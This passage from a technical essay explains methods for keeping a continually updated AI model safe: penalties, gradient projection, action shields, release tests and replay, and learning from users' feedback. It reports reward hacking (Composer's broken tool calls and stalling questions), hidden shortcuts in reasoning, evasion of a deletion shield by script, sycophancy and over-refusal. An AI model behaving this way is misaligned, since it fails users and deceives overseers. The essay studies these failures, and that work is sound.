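A fixed reference also limits changes that the developer wants. Many training methods reduce the reward by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, instead of setting a hard limit on distance. With only two possible answers, the policy that maximizes this reduced reward multiplies the reference's odds of the better-rewarded answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose users reward the assistant for choosing tabs, and $\Delta r/\beta$ is 1. If the reference chooses tabs 20% of the time, training raises that share to 40% and no higher, however long it continues. If the developer makes each result the new reference and trains again, the share rises to 65% and then 83%.

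The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests if the users who send them reward compliance just as strongly. A fixed reference holds compliance at 2.7%, while renewing the reference twice raises it to 6.9% and then 17%.

Research on training gives good reasons to renew the reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL penalty can come to dominate and shrink the updates, and that periodically resetting the reference to a recent version lets the model keep improving. Weakening the penalty instead is less reliable. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training with a fixed reference drives that probability close to zero even while the average reward rises, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. With repeated resets,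 the penalty can be strong enough to prevent this without stopping progress. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which gradually weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resetting the reference.

A fixed reference also protects newer skills poorly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, on coding tasks, a stronger penalty preserved most of what the original model could solve but sharply limited what it gained. The penalty was less effective at retaining solutions the model learned during training.

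All four works measure reward or ability, so they don't show that resets are safe. A developer can use two references, a recent one to keep learning stable and the original one to judge safety. Guo and colleagues do this in SafeAnchor, where the KL term uses the previous checkpoint and the refusal check uses the original.

Eventually the developer will also need to renew the safety reference, for example when moving to a new base model. A person should make that decision after a full set of tests, because each renewal resets the tolerance. If the developer renews the reference every quarter and each new one may score 5% lower than the last, the model's score can fall to 81% of its original value within a year. A minimum score that stays the same across renewals prevents this.

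### How constraints go wrong

The simplest failure is to leave out a harm. The invented assistant's main limit covers compliance with harmful requests but not security holes in code written for harmless requests. If users prefer shorter code and an update teaches the assistant to skip security checks, it may still pass every test. An average can also hide harms that the developer did include. In SafeAnchor's three-part score, a six-point fall in refusals lowers the overall score by only two points.

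Often the developer can measure only a proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with the harm. The learned costs discussed earlier come from people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. These comparisons don't show where harm begins, since adding 5 to every cost leaves them all unchanged, so Safe RLHF also trains on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. But ten answers provide ten labels and 45 possible comparisons, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels, so the less safe of two harmless answers still receives a high cost. It gives two examples of answers labelled safe that the older cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, but these don't show how common the fault is. An adapting assistant trained with such a cost would gradually learn to refuse harmless work.

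A proxy can also stop working because the system learns from it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, separate from any production model, and did not involve a deployed system learning from users. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the model had not become more honest. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

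A developer who had written the constraint as "the reasoning rarely mentions shortcuts" would have recorded a large improvement. This is a reason for the developer of the invented assistant to keep at least one measure of each serious harm out of the reward. Even that measure loses some value if the developer uses it to choose among hundreds of updates, because some updates will score well by luck or because of gaps in the measure.

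Constraints can also conflict. One rule may require the assistant to ask before it deletes anything, while another requires it to finish overnight jobs without waking anyone. When a job needs a deletion, no action satisfies both, and an assistant that learns from feedback will follow whichever rule users happen to reward. The developer has to rank the rules in advance, for instance by deciding that the job should fail. Chen and colleagues distinguish such conflicts from forgetting, in which a model stops following a norm that still applies, and note that most existing methods address only forgetting. They suggest keeping safety rules in frozen layers and putting changing preferences in adapters. This would protect the safety rules from later training, but people would still have to decide which rules to freeze.

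Norms change, as when a new law forbids something that was acceptable at release. Chen and colleagues consider it unsettled how far new preferences should override old ones and whether safety should always take priority over local preferences. Comparing the model with a fixed reference doesn't resolve either question, and it may preserve the old norm. Suppose a new rule requires the assistant to refuse a kind of request that the reference checkpoint refused only 40% of the time. With a 5% tolerance, the safety condition would accept a refusal rate of 38%. For a new rule, the developer has to choose the required level directly, because the rule is meant to change how the old checkpoint behaved.

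## Enforcing the constraints during an update

A developer can enforce a written limit by subtracting a penalty from the training reward, removing the harmful part of each training step, blocking forbidden actions while the system runs, or refusing to release an update until data show that it meets the limit. Much of the theory comes from simulated robots and small prediction problems. Three studies of small language models measure how well safety training survives further training.

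### Penalties with an adjustable weight

With a penalty, the model trains on its reward minus $\lambda$ times the measured cost. No fixed $\lambda$ suits every problem, so developers usually adjust it after each update, with a simpler form of the rule from online learning:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(c - d)).$$

Here $c$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the invented assistant complies with 3% of harmful test requests, its limit is 1% and $\alpha$ is 10. Then $\lambda$ rises by $10 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.2$. If the next version also complies with 3%, $\lambda$ rises by another 0.2, and it keeps rising until the penalty for breaking the limit outweighs the benefit.

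Under certain assumptions, this process settles on the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the proofs require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the model, so many versions may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that such violations are common in practice. These violations matter little if the developer releases only the final version, but if the assistant updates every five hours, its users receive the versions in between, including any that break the limit.

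The rule also tends to overshoot. Because $\lambda$ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, it peaks just as compliance gets back to 1%. Training then keeps pushing compliance down, and the assistant may start to refuse harmless requests. $\lambda$ falls slowly because compliance cannot go below zero, which limits each decrease to $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ per update. A single version that complied with half the harmful requests would add 4.9, which would take at least 49 updates, or ten days, to undo. Once $\lambda$ is low enough that training rewards violations again, compliance can climb past the limit before $\lambda$ rises enough to stop it. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost and the penalty oscillate like this throughout the training of a simulated robot.

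The ordinary rule responds only to the accumulated excess. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which makes the rule a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Suppose the assistant's excess over three updates is 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The ordinary rule, starting from zero, gives penalties of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Adding 20 times the current excess changes them to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the penalty is strongest at the start and falls as the violation shrinks.

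This reduced the swings in simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later set of robot tests, found that the PID version earned similar rewards to the ordinary version and was strongly unsafe less often. Neither work tested language models, where measurement adds noise. If the true compliance rate is 1% and the developer estimates it from 200 requests, chance alone typically moves $\lambda$ by about 0.07 at each update.

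### Projecting the training step

With a penalty on harm, a large enough reward can still outweigh some harm. Gradient projection instead removes the part of a training step that would raise the loss on a set of safety examples.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its task loss is $g = (3, -4)$, and the gradient of its safety loss is $s = (0, 1)$. Ordinary training steps against the task gradient, in the direction $(-3, 4)$. With a step size of 0.01 the second weight rises by 0.04, and so does the safety loss. Projection replaces $g$ with

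$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s = (3, -4) + 4\,(0, 1) = (3, 0).$$

The step is now $(-0.03, 0)$, which leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. The task loss falls by about 0.09 instead of 0.25, so protecting the safety loss reduces progress on the task by nearly two thirds in this example. When the two gradients don't conflict, some versions of the method don't change the step.

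"To first order" means that the guarantee assumes the safety loss is linear in the weights. Suppose the loss is instead $w_2 + w_1^2$, and both weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, start at zero. The gradient at that point is still $(0, 1)$. Ten projected steps with step size 0.1 move $w_1$ to −3 and raise the safety loss to 9, although the linear approximation predicts no change. If the developer recomputes the safety gradient before every step, the loss rises by only about 0.09, nearly all of it in the first step. Recomputing takes more computation and still leaves a small error at each step. An error of 0.0001 per step adds up to 1 over 10,000 steps.

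The task loss is curved too. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this curvature in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* to explain why training on harmless data damages refusals. They assume that safety depends strongly on a few directions in the weights. Training may begin at right angles to those directions and then bend towards them, because the task gradient changes as the weights move. Under their conditions, movement along the sensitive directions grows early in training at least as the square of the training time $t$, and the safety loss grows as the square of that movement, so at least as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which would look like a sudden failure after a safe start.

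Springer and colleagues conclude that projection offers false reassurance, but their theorem describes ordinary training that happens to start in a harmless direction. If the developer projects every step away from the same sensitive directions, the weights never move along them and this kind of drift cannot occur. But the sensitive directions themselves change as the model changes. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a single check at the start, or to a list of directions that nobody updates.

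The experiments used models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. A score measured how far training had moved the weights along sensitive directions. When all the weights could change, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It did not clearly separate them when training used LoRA adapters, which developers often use for updates.

Projection also protects only the behavior that the safety examples cover. If the hypothetical assistant's safety examples all concern stolen passwords, an update step can leave the loss on those examples unchanged and still make the assistant less likely to refuse to write ransomware.

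### Blocking forbidden actions

Shielding works while the system runs. A separate program checks each action that the model proposes, $\tilde a_t$, against the set $A(s_t)$ of actions allowed in the current state:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \tilde a_t & \text{if } \tilde a_t \in A(s_t), \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the shield detects every forbidden action and always has a safe alternative, it prevents all forbidden actions, however the latest update changed the weights. Neither penalties nor projection can guarantee this. Shielding therefore suits rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a live database.

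A safe alternative may not exist if the shield acts too late. Braking doesn't help a car that is already a metre from a wall, so the shield has to look ahead. The coding assistant's problem is easier because it can usually wait for the user, but stopping a database move halfway through could leave the data in two places.

Recognising the action is harder, and learning can make it harder still. Suppose the assistant attempts 100 unconfirmed deletions a day. The shield stops 95 direct commands but misses five inside scripts the assistant wrote. Only the five scripted jobs finish and earn a reward, so training on these outcomes makes deletion by script more common. The count of blocked commands falls, which looks like progress. A penalty for each blocked command would strengthen this tendency. The developer can avoid this by checking what happened to the database and excluding every job with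 an unconfirmed deletion from the training data.

Shields also take effort to build. Stooke and colleagues report that earlier methods for robots, which combined corrections to single actions with projection, had mixed success compared with plain penalties and were considerably harder to implement.

### Releasing only updates that pass a test

The developer can also train without enforcing the constraints and then test whether the result meets them. The release test in the previous section, with its accepted chance $\delta$ of a wrong pass, comes from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019). The test needs separate data because training picks a candidate that does well on the training data, so results on that data overstate how well it performs. The test's guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was trained, which makes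 it useful for neural networks, where the convergence proofs behind penalties rarely hold exactly.

One experiment compared this test with a penalty, using the task of choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar still often returned dosing rules that made low blood sugar more common. The algorithm with the safety test never did so in 200 trials, and it could find safe improvements with one to five months of data. In a second experiment, models predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Versions with the safety test kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

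According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), versions of the method with a strict guarantee tend to need too much data to be practical, so the usable ones rely on statistical approximations and keep the chance of failure only approximately below $\delta$. Rare harms require even more data. To show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical assistant causes a certain harm in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the developer needs about 30,000 test cases with no failures.

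Chittepu and colleagues applied the procedure to language models with up to 3 billion weights. They trained each candidate with an adjustable penalty on a pessimistic estimate of harm, the average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This caution did not make the answers less helpful than those from Safe RLHF. In comparisons on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated them more helpful 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time.

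In 30 trials with the smallest model and an accepted failure chance of 10%, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This is limited evidence, because 30 trials without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject an unsafe one. Training and the test also used the same learned cost model to define harm, so any harm that model fails to detect would be missed in both.

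Two assumptions are hard to meet for a system that keeps learning. Chittepu and colleagues assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, but they warn that users may rephrase harmful requests or send once-rare kinds more often. The calculation also assumes a single attempt, so retrying after a failure adds to the risk, as frequent updates do. If ten candidates are each slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

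### Replaying old examples and merging models

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated refusal as an old skill that a model forgets when it learns a new one, and tested standard remedies for forgetting. They first gave base models safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they trained adapters on one new task: school mathematics, judging film reviews or writing Python. Afterwards they measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

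The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old skill into the new training. A version called DER also stores the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During later training it penalises any change in those scores:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2.$$

Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 5 and "Sure" a score of 1 for a harmful request. If an update changes these scores to 4 and 3, the squared change is $1 + 4 = 5$. "Sorry" still scores higher, so the model would pass a test of refusals, but DER already pushes the scores back toward their original values.

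A-GEM computes a safety gradient from stored examples and projects the task gradient whenever the two conflict. EWC, which needs no stored examples during the new training, estimates how important each weight was for safety and penalises changes to the important ones.

Merging combines models after training. For each weight, MagMax, the method in this study, keeps the larger of two changes from the base model, regardless of sign: the change after safety training or the change after the new task. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 after safety training and 0.53 after the new task. The changes are 0.08 and 0.03, so the merged weight is 0.58, if the method does not rescale the change. If the new task had moved the weight to 0.38, MagMax would keep that change of −0.12 and discard the safety change.

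The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B after training on harmless data.

| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics solved | Attack success after Python | Python solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER (replay) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM (projection) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC (penalty on weight changes) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
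| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The two methods that kept using safety examples during the new training did far better than the two that didn't. DER modestly reduced the mathematics score, by 2.8 points, or about a ninth of the problems the model would otherwise have solved. DER needed few safety examples, by default 250 for 5,000 mathematics problems. In a harder test with some harmful training data, cutting the number to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

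That harder test replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful requests and harmful answers. Attack success was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM and 2.3% with DER. A-GEM's projection probably worked less well because the harmful examples directly oppose the safety examples, so their gradients conflict much more.

DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests, a drawback the task scores don't measure. After the same training, it refused 14.4% of requests that only looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Python as the task, it refused 16.1%. A coding assistant's users often ask how to kill a process or attack their own test server, so refusals like these would annoy them. If the assistant then learned from their annoyance, their feedback would counteract the replayed refusals.

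### Safety over several updates

Alssum and colleagues trained each model on only one new task. Guo and colleagues trained models on medicine, law and code in turn, using SafeAnchor, a method that combines projection with replay. SafeAnchor uses its 500 safety examples to find the sensitive directions in the adapter weights, and about eight per layer account for 90% of the measured sensitivity. It removes these directions from each task gradient, though less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. After training on each field, it updates the list of directions and checks refusals. If refusals have fallen too far, it trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task.

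The table adds the other methods to the earlier results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and uses the same three-part safety score. The task score is the average result on tests in the three fields.

| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three fields | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA (corrects the adapter after training) | 61.3 | 57.8 |
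| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad (projection) | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor kept most of the original safety, but its task performance was 1.3 points lower and it took about 1.3 times the computing time. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 82.6 with SafeAnchor and to 39.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, while SafeAnchor's task score was 1.5 points lower. On Llama, the two other baselines, O-LoRA and Vaccine, scored 48.7 and 58.9 for safety.

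Projection produced most of the gain. Strict projection alone raised the safety score from about 44 to 79.6, and relaxing it in less sensitive layers raised the score to 82.4. The second increase is surprising because relaxing projection allows more movement along the supposedly sensitive directions. The list of these directions may be a less accurate guide to safety than the theory suggests. When the list was not updated, the full method's score fell from 85.2 to 80.1, which is consistent with the concern that sensitive directions change during training. Replay was needed after only three of 15 training stages and added 1.5 points on average.

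The weak result for mixing in safety data seems to contradict the success of replay in *Unforgotten Safety*, but the studies differ in their safety data, tests and number of tasks. Guo and colleagues also did not test DER, which preserves the safe model's scores as well as its answers. *GradShield* (2026) cites evidence that seemingly minor choices in evaluation can greatly change measured safety. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them, and these results do not show whether SafeAnchor is better than DER.

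Bach and colleagues protect safety without stored safety examples by training only on examples whose gradients are close to the median size, as the previous section described. In their longer experiment, three models learned four tasks in turn: following general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives averages over the training stages, so it doesn't show the final models' results separately.

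| Model | Attack success, all data | Attack success, selected data | Task average, all data | Task average, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 10.2% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 18.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 6.0% | 54.2% | 58.1% |

In the shorter experiment, attack success before any training was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for LLaMA, so training on the selected data still did considerable damage. The damage was smaller than with other data partly because of which examples the method chose, and not just because it used fewer. Training on a random fifth of the data gave an attack success of 31.1% on Qwen2.5. Shrinking large gradients instead of dropping the examples gave 31.2%, and penalizing KL divergence from the original model gave 33.5%. EWC and O-LoRA, which trains each task in separate directions of the weights, came closer to the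 selection method's result, at 17.4% and 16.5%.

Task performance held up because the models forgot less. Immediately after the mathematics training, Qwen3 solved 69.9% of problems when trained on selected data and 76.6% when trained on all the data, so selection made it learn less at first. After the medical training, it solved 67.4% with selected data and 44.1% with all the data. Training took 1.5 times as long with selection. The method also discards four fifths of each batch, which might be a problem for a developer with little useful feedback.

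The results vary widely, however. For LLaMA, the average of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points across stages and runs. Two other task orders gave attack success of 1.0% and 0.8% with the same model, so task order may matter more than the choice of method. SafeAnchor was much less sensitive to order, with a final safety score between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six orders of its three fields. This is an advantage for online adaptation, because a developer can't choose the order in which users bring their work.

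### How far the experiments reach

The longest sequence in the three studies is SafeAnchor's extension to five fields, while the invented assistant updates 432 times in 90 days. If each five-hour update lowered the safety score by about two points, as each of those fields did, a score of 91.4 would reach zero within ten days. The real decline would probably be slower, since successive updates on similar work may interfere less than a switch from law to code, but no result here shows that it would stop. Guo and colleagues also note that a long sequence might use up the directions in which the model can learn without affecting safety, although they saw no sign of this after five fields.

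All the models had between 2 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models return more strongly to their earlier behaviour when trained further. If so, the methods would have to counteract a stronger effect in a frontier model, and the low-compute settings that worked here might not be enough.

The tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Guo and colleagues also test truthfulness and bias, and Bach and colleagues also test truthfulness and common sense. None of the studies tests whether a model starts putting security holes in harmless programs, skipping confirmations or misreporting its own work. Since projection and replay protect the behaviour in their safety examples, a developer who worries about those harms has to collect examples that cover them too.

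The attacks were also simple. Guo and colleagues added optimised strings of text to harmful requests, and SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of them, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative. But their attack ran for only 20 optimisation steps, and the full version uses 500. Alssum and colleagues did not disguise the harmful examples they put into the training data. A user who knew how the invented assistant selects its data could write harmful examples with gradients of ordinary size, or ask for kinds of harm that the replayed examples don't include. None of the three studies tested an attacker who adapts to the defence in this way.

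## Learning from users' reactions

The developer of the invented assistant can limit an update, but still has to decide what the assistant should learn from. If it learns from live use, the developer has to use people's actions as a substitute for a judgement of quality. Cursor has described how it turns those actions into rewards for its coding model, Composer. Cursor's experience, OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of ChatGPT and several studies of user ratings suggest that users' reactions help correct the faults users notice, but can reinforce faults that please them.

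### From a keypress to a reward

Cursor first used live feedback to train Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. Tab earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

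$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so Tab does best by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on whether Tab can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

Training then follows a policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R$ be the reward. The average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

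$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

For each suggestion that users saw, training computes the weight change that would make it more likely and multiplies that change by the reward, so accepted suggestions become more common and rejected ones rarer.

The average is over the current version's own actions, which is why Tab needs fresh reactions. Suppose the invented assistant can offer a short suggestion, which users accept 75% of the time, or a long one, which they accept 85% of the time. The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so training should favour the long one. The current checkpoint offers each half the time. The push towards each suggestion is its share of the data, times 0.5 for the current even split, times its average reward. With data from the current checkpoint, the push is 0.125 for the short suggestion and 0.15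 for the long one. With data from an older checkpoint that offered the short suggestion 90% of the time, the pushes are 0.225 and 0.03, so training would favour the worse suggestion because the older version tried it more often. The developer could correct for this by reweighting the old data, which would mean counting each long suggestion five times, but weights that large amplify the noise in the feedback.

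Composer does larger jobs than Tab, such as editing several files, and its training repeats a longer cycle:

1. The code editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
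4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the current checkpoint.

This takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data comes from the current checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They train on data from real users because simulating people introduces errors, although computers can be simulated very accurately.

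Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. If users accept 30% of the invented assistant's suggestions, the measured rates in two five-hour cycles of 20,800 interactions will typically differ by about 0.45 percentage points through chance alone. A developer with that much traffic could not tell whether a single update had raised acceptance by 0.1 points. In live use, each request also gets only one answer and one reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an outside reproduction of Tab's training, therefore could not use the common method of comparing several answers to the same request. Its small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but an AI judge replaced the users, so the result is only weak evidence about live feedback.

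Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and found modest gains. The rate at which the model's edits persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. However, the first two measures closely resemble the reactions that training rewards, so a model can improve them without becoming more useful. More edits will persist if an assistant attempts only easy ones, and Composer did learn to avoid difficult edits.

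### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer acts by making tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and the invented assistant has a 40% chance of completing a difficult job. A real attempt then gets −0.2 on average. A discarded broken call adds nothing to the policy gradient, just as if its reward were zero. Training therefore never directly rewards broken calls, but it keeps making real attempts less likely, which makes broken calls more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If each one gets −1, a real attempt is again the better choice.

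The other hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring that rate, and it changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

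In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's simplified reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, but this is intentional, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. Someone who asks for an edit and gets a question instead loses time. A developer who adapts a reward from one product to another should therefore check how it scores the model for doing nothing.

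### Which hacks users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users object because they are trying to finish their work, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

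The argument depends mostly on that condition. Broken calls and needless questions get in users' way immediately, so users have a reason to complain. But their annoyance did not correct the training by itself, and the reward favoured both hacks until Cursor's engineers changed it.

A live test at Meta shows that users can even reward a hack. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million requests.

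| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. Of the three versions, it did best on the measure the reward was meant to improve, receiving about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but it also produced about 2,080 more replies containing "bye".

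The heart predictor also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether users notice harm. They used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might give people false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements or lead them to act against their values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe problem, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received more thumbs-up than average.

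When there were signs that harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. Ratings were much lower when people had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. This fits the view that ratings reveal harm mainly when users recognise it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

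Replacing raw ratings with scores from a preference model does not fully solve the problem. Such a model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts designed to elicit these harms, it sometimes scored the harmful reply higher.

Some harm falls on people who give no rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 2,405 participants that one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants still rated the flattering replies more highly, and the other person in the conflict could not rate them. A coding assistant can cause similar harm when a programmer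 gladly accepts code with a security hole and the programmer's customers later lose their data. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that immediately interrupt a user's work.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

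The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of stored memories and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

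Two additions to a model's reward can together push it towards flattery even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer then adds another signal that gives the same scores as the thumbs reward and also has a 20% weight, the primary reward's share falls to 60%. The flattering answer now scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

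OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and an A/B test that measures approval can't show that approval has become a poor guide to quality. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

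The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

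This was an ordinary new version that people had assembled, tested and approved, so periodic retraining on users' reactions has the same weakness as continuous updating. But OpenAI had only one update to withdraw. A developer with a five-hour cycle would have released about 19 versions between Thursday and Monday, and the flattery might have built up across many of them.

Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through every checkpoint of fully open models and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning, before training on people's preferences begins. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because the preference data in that study came from annotators, not from live ratings by ChatGPT's users. A model may already tend to flatter when live training starts, and a reward based on approval can strengthen that tendency.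 Removing the thumbs reward would prevent this strengthening but would not remove flattery the model had already learned.

### Learning to manipulate a minority

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more serious possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and learned from the ratings they received, as it would in live use.

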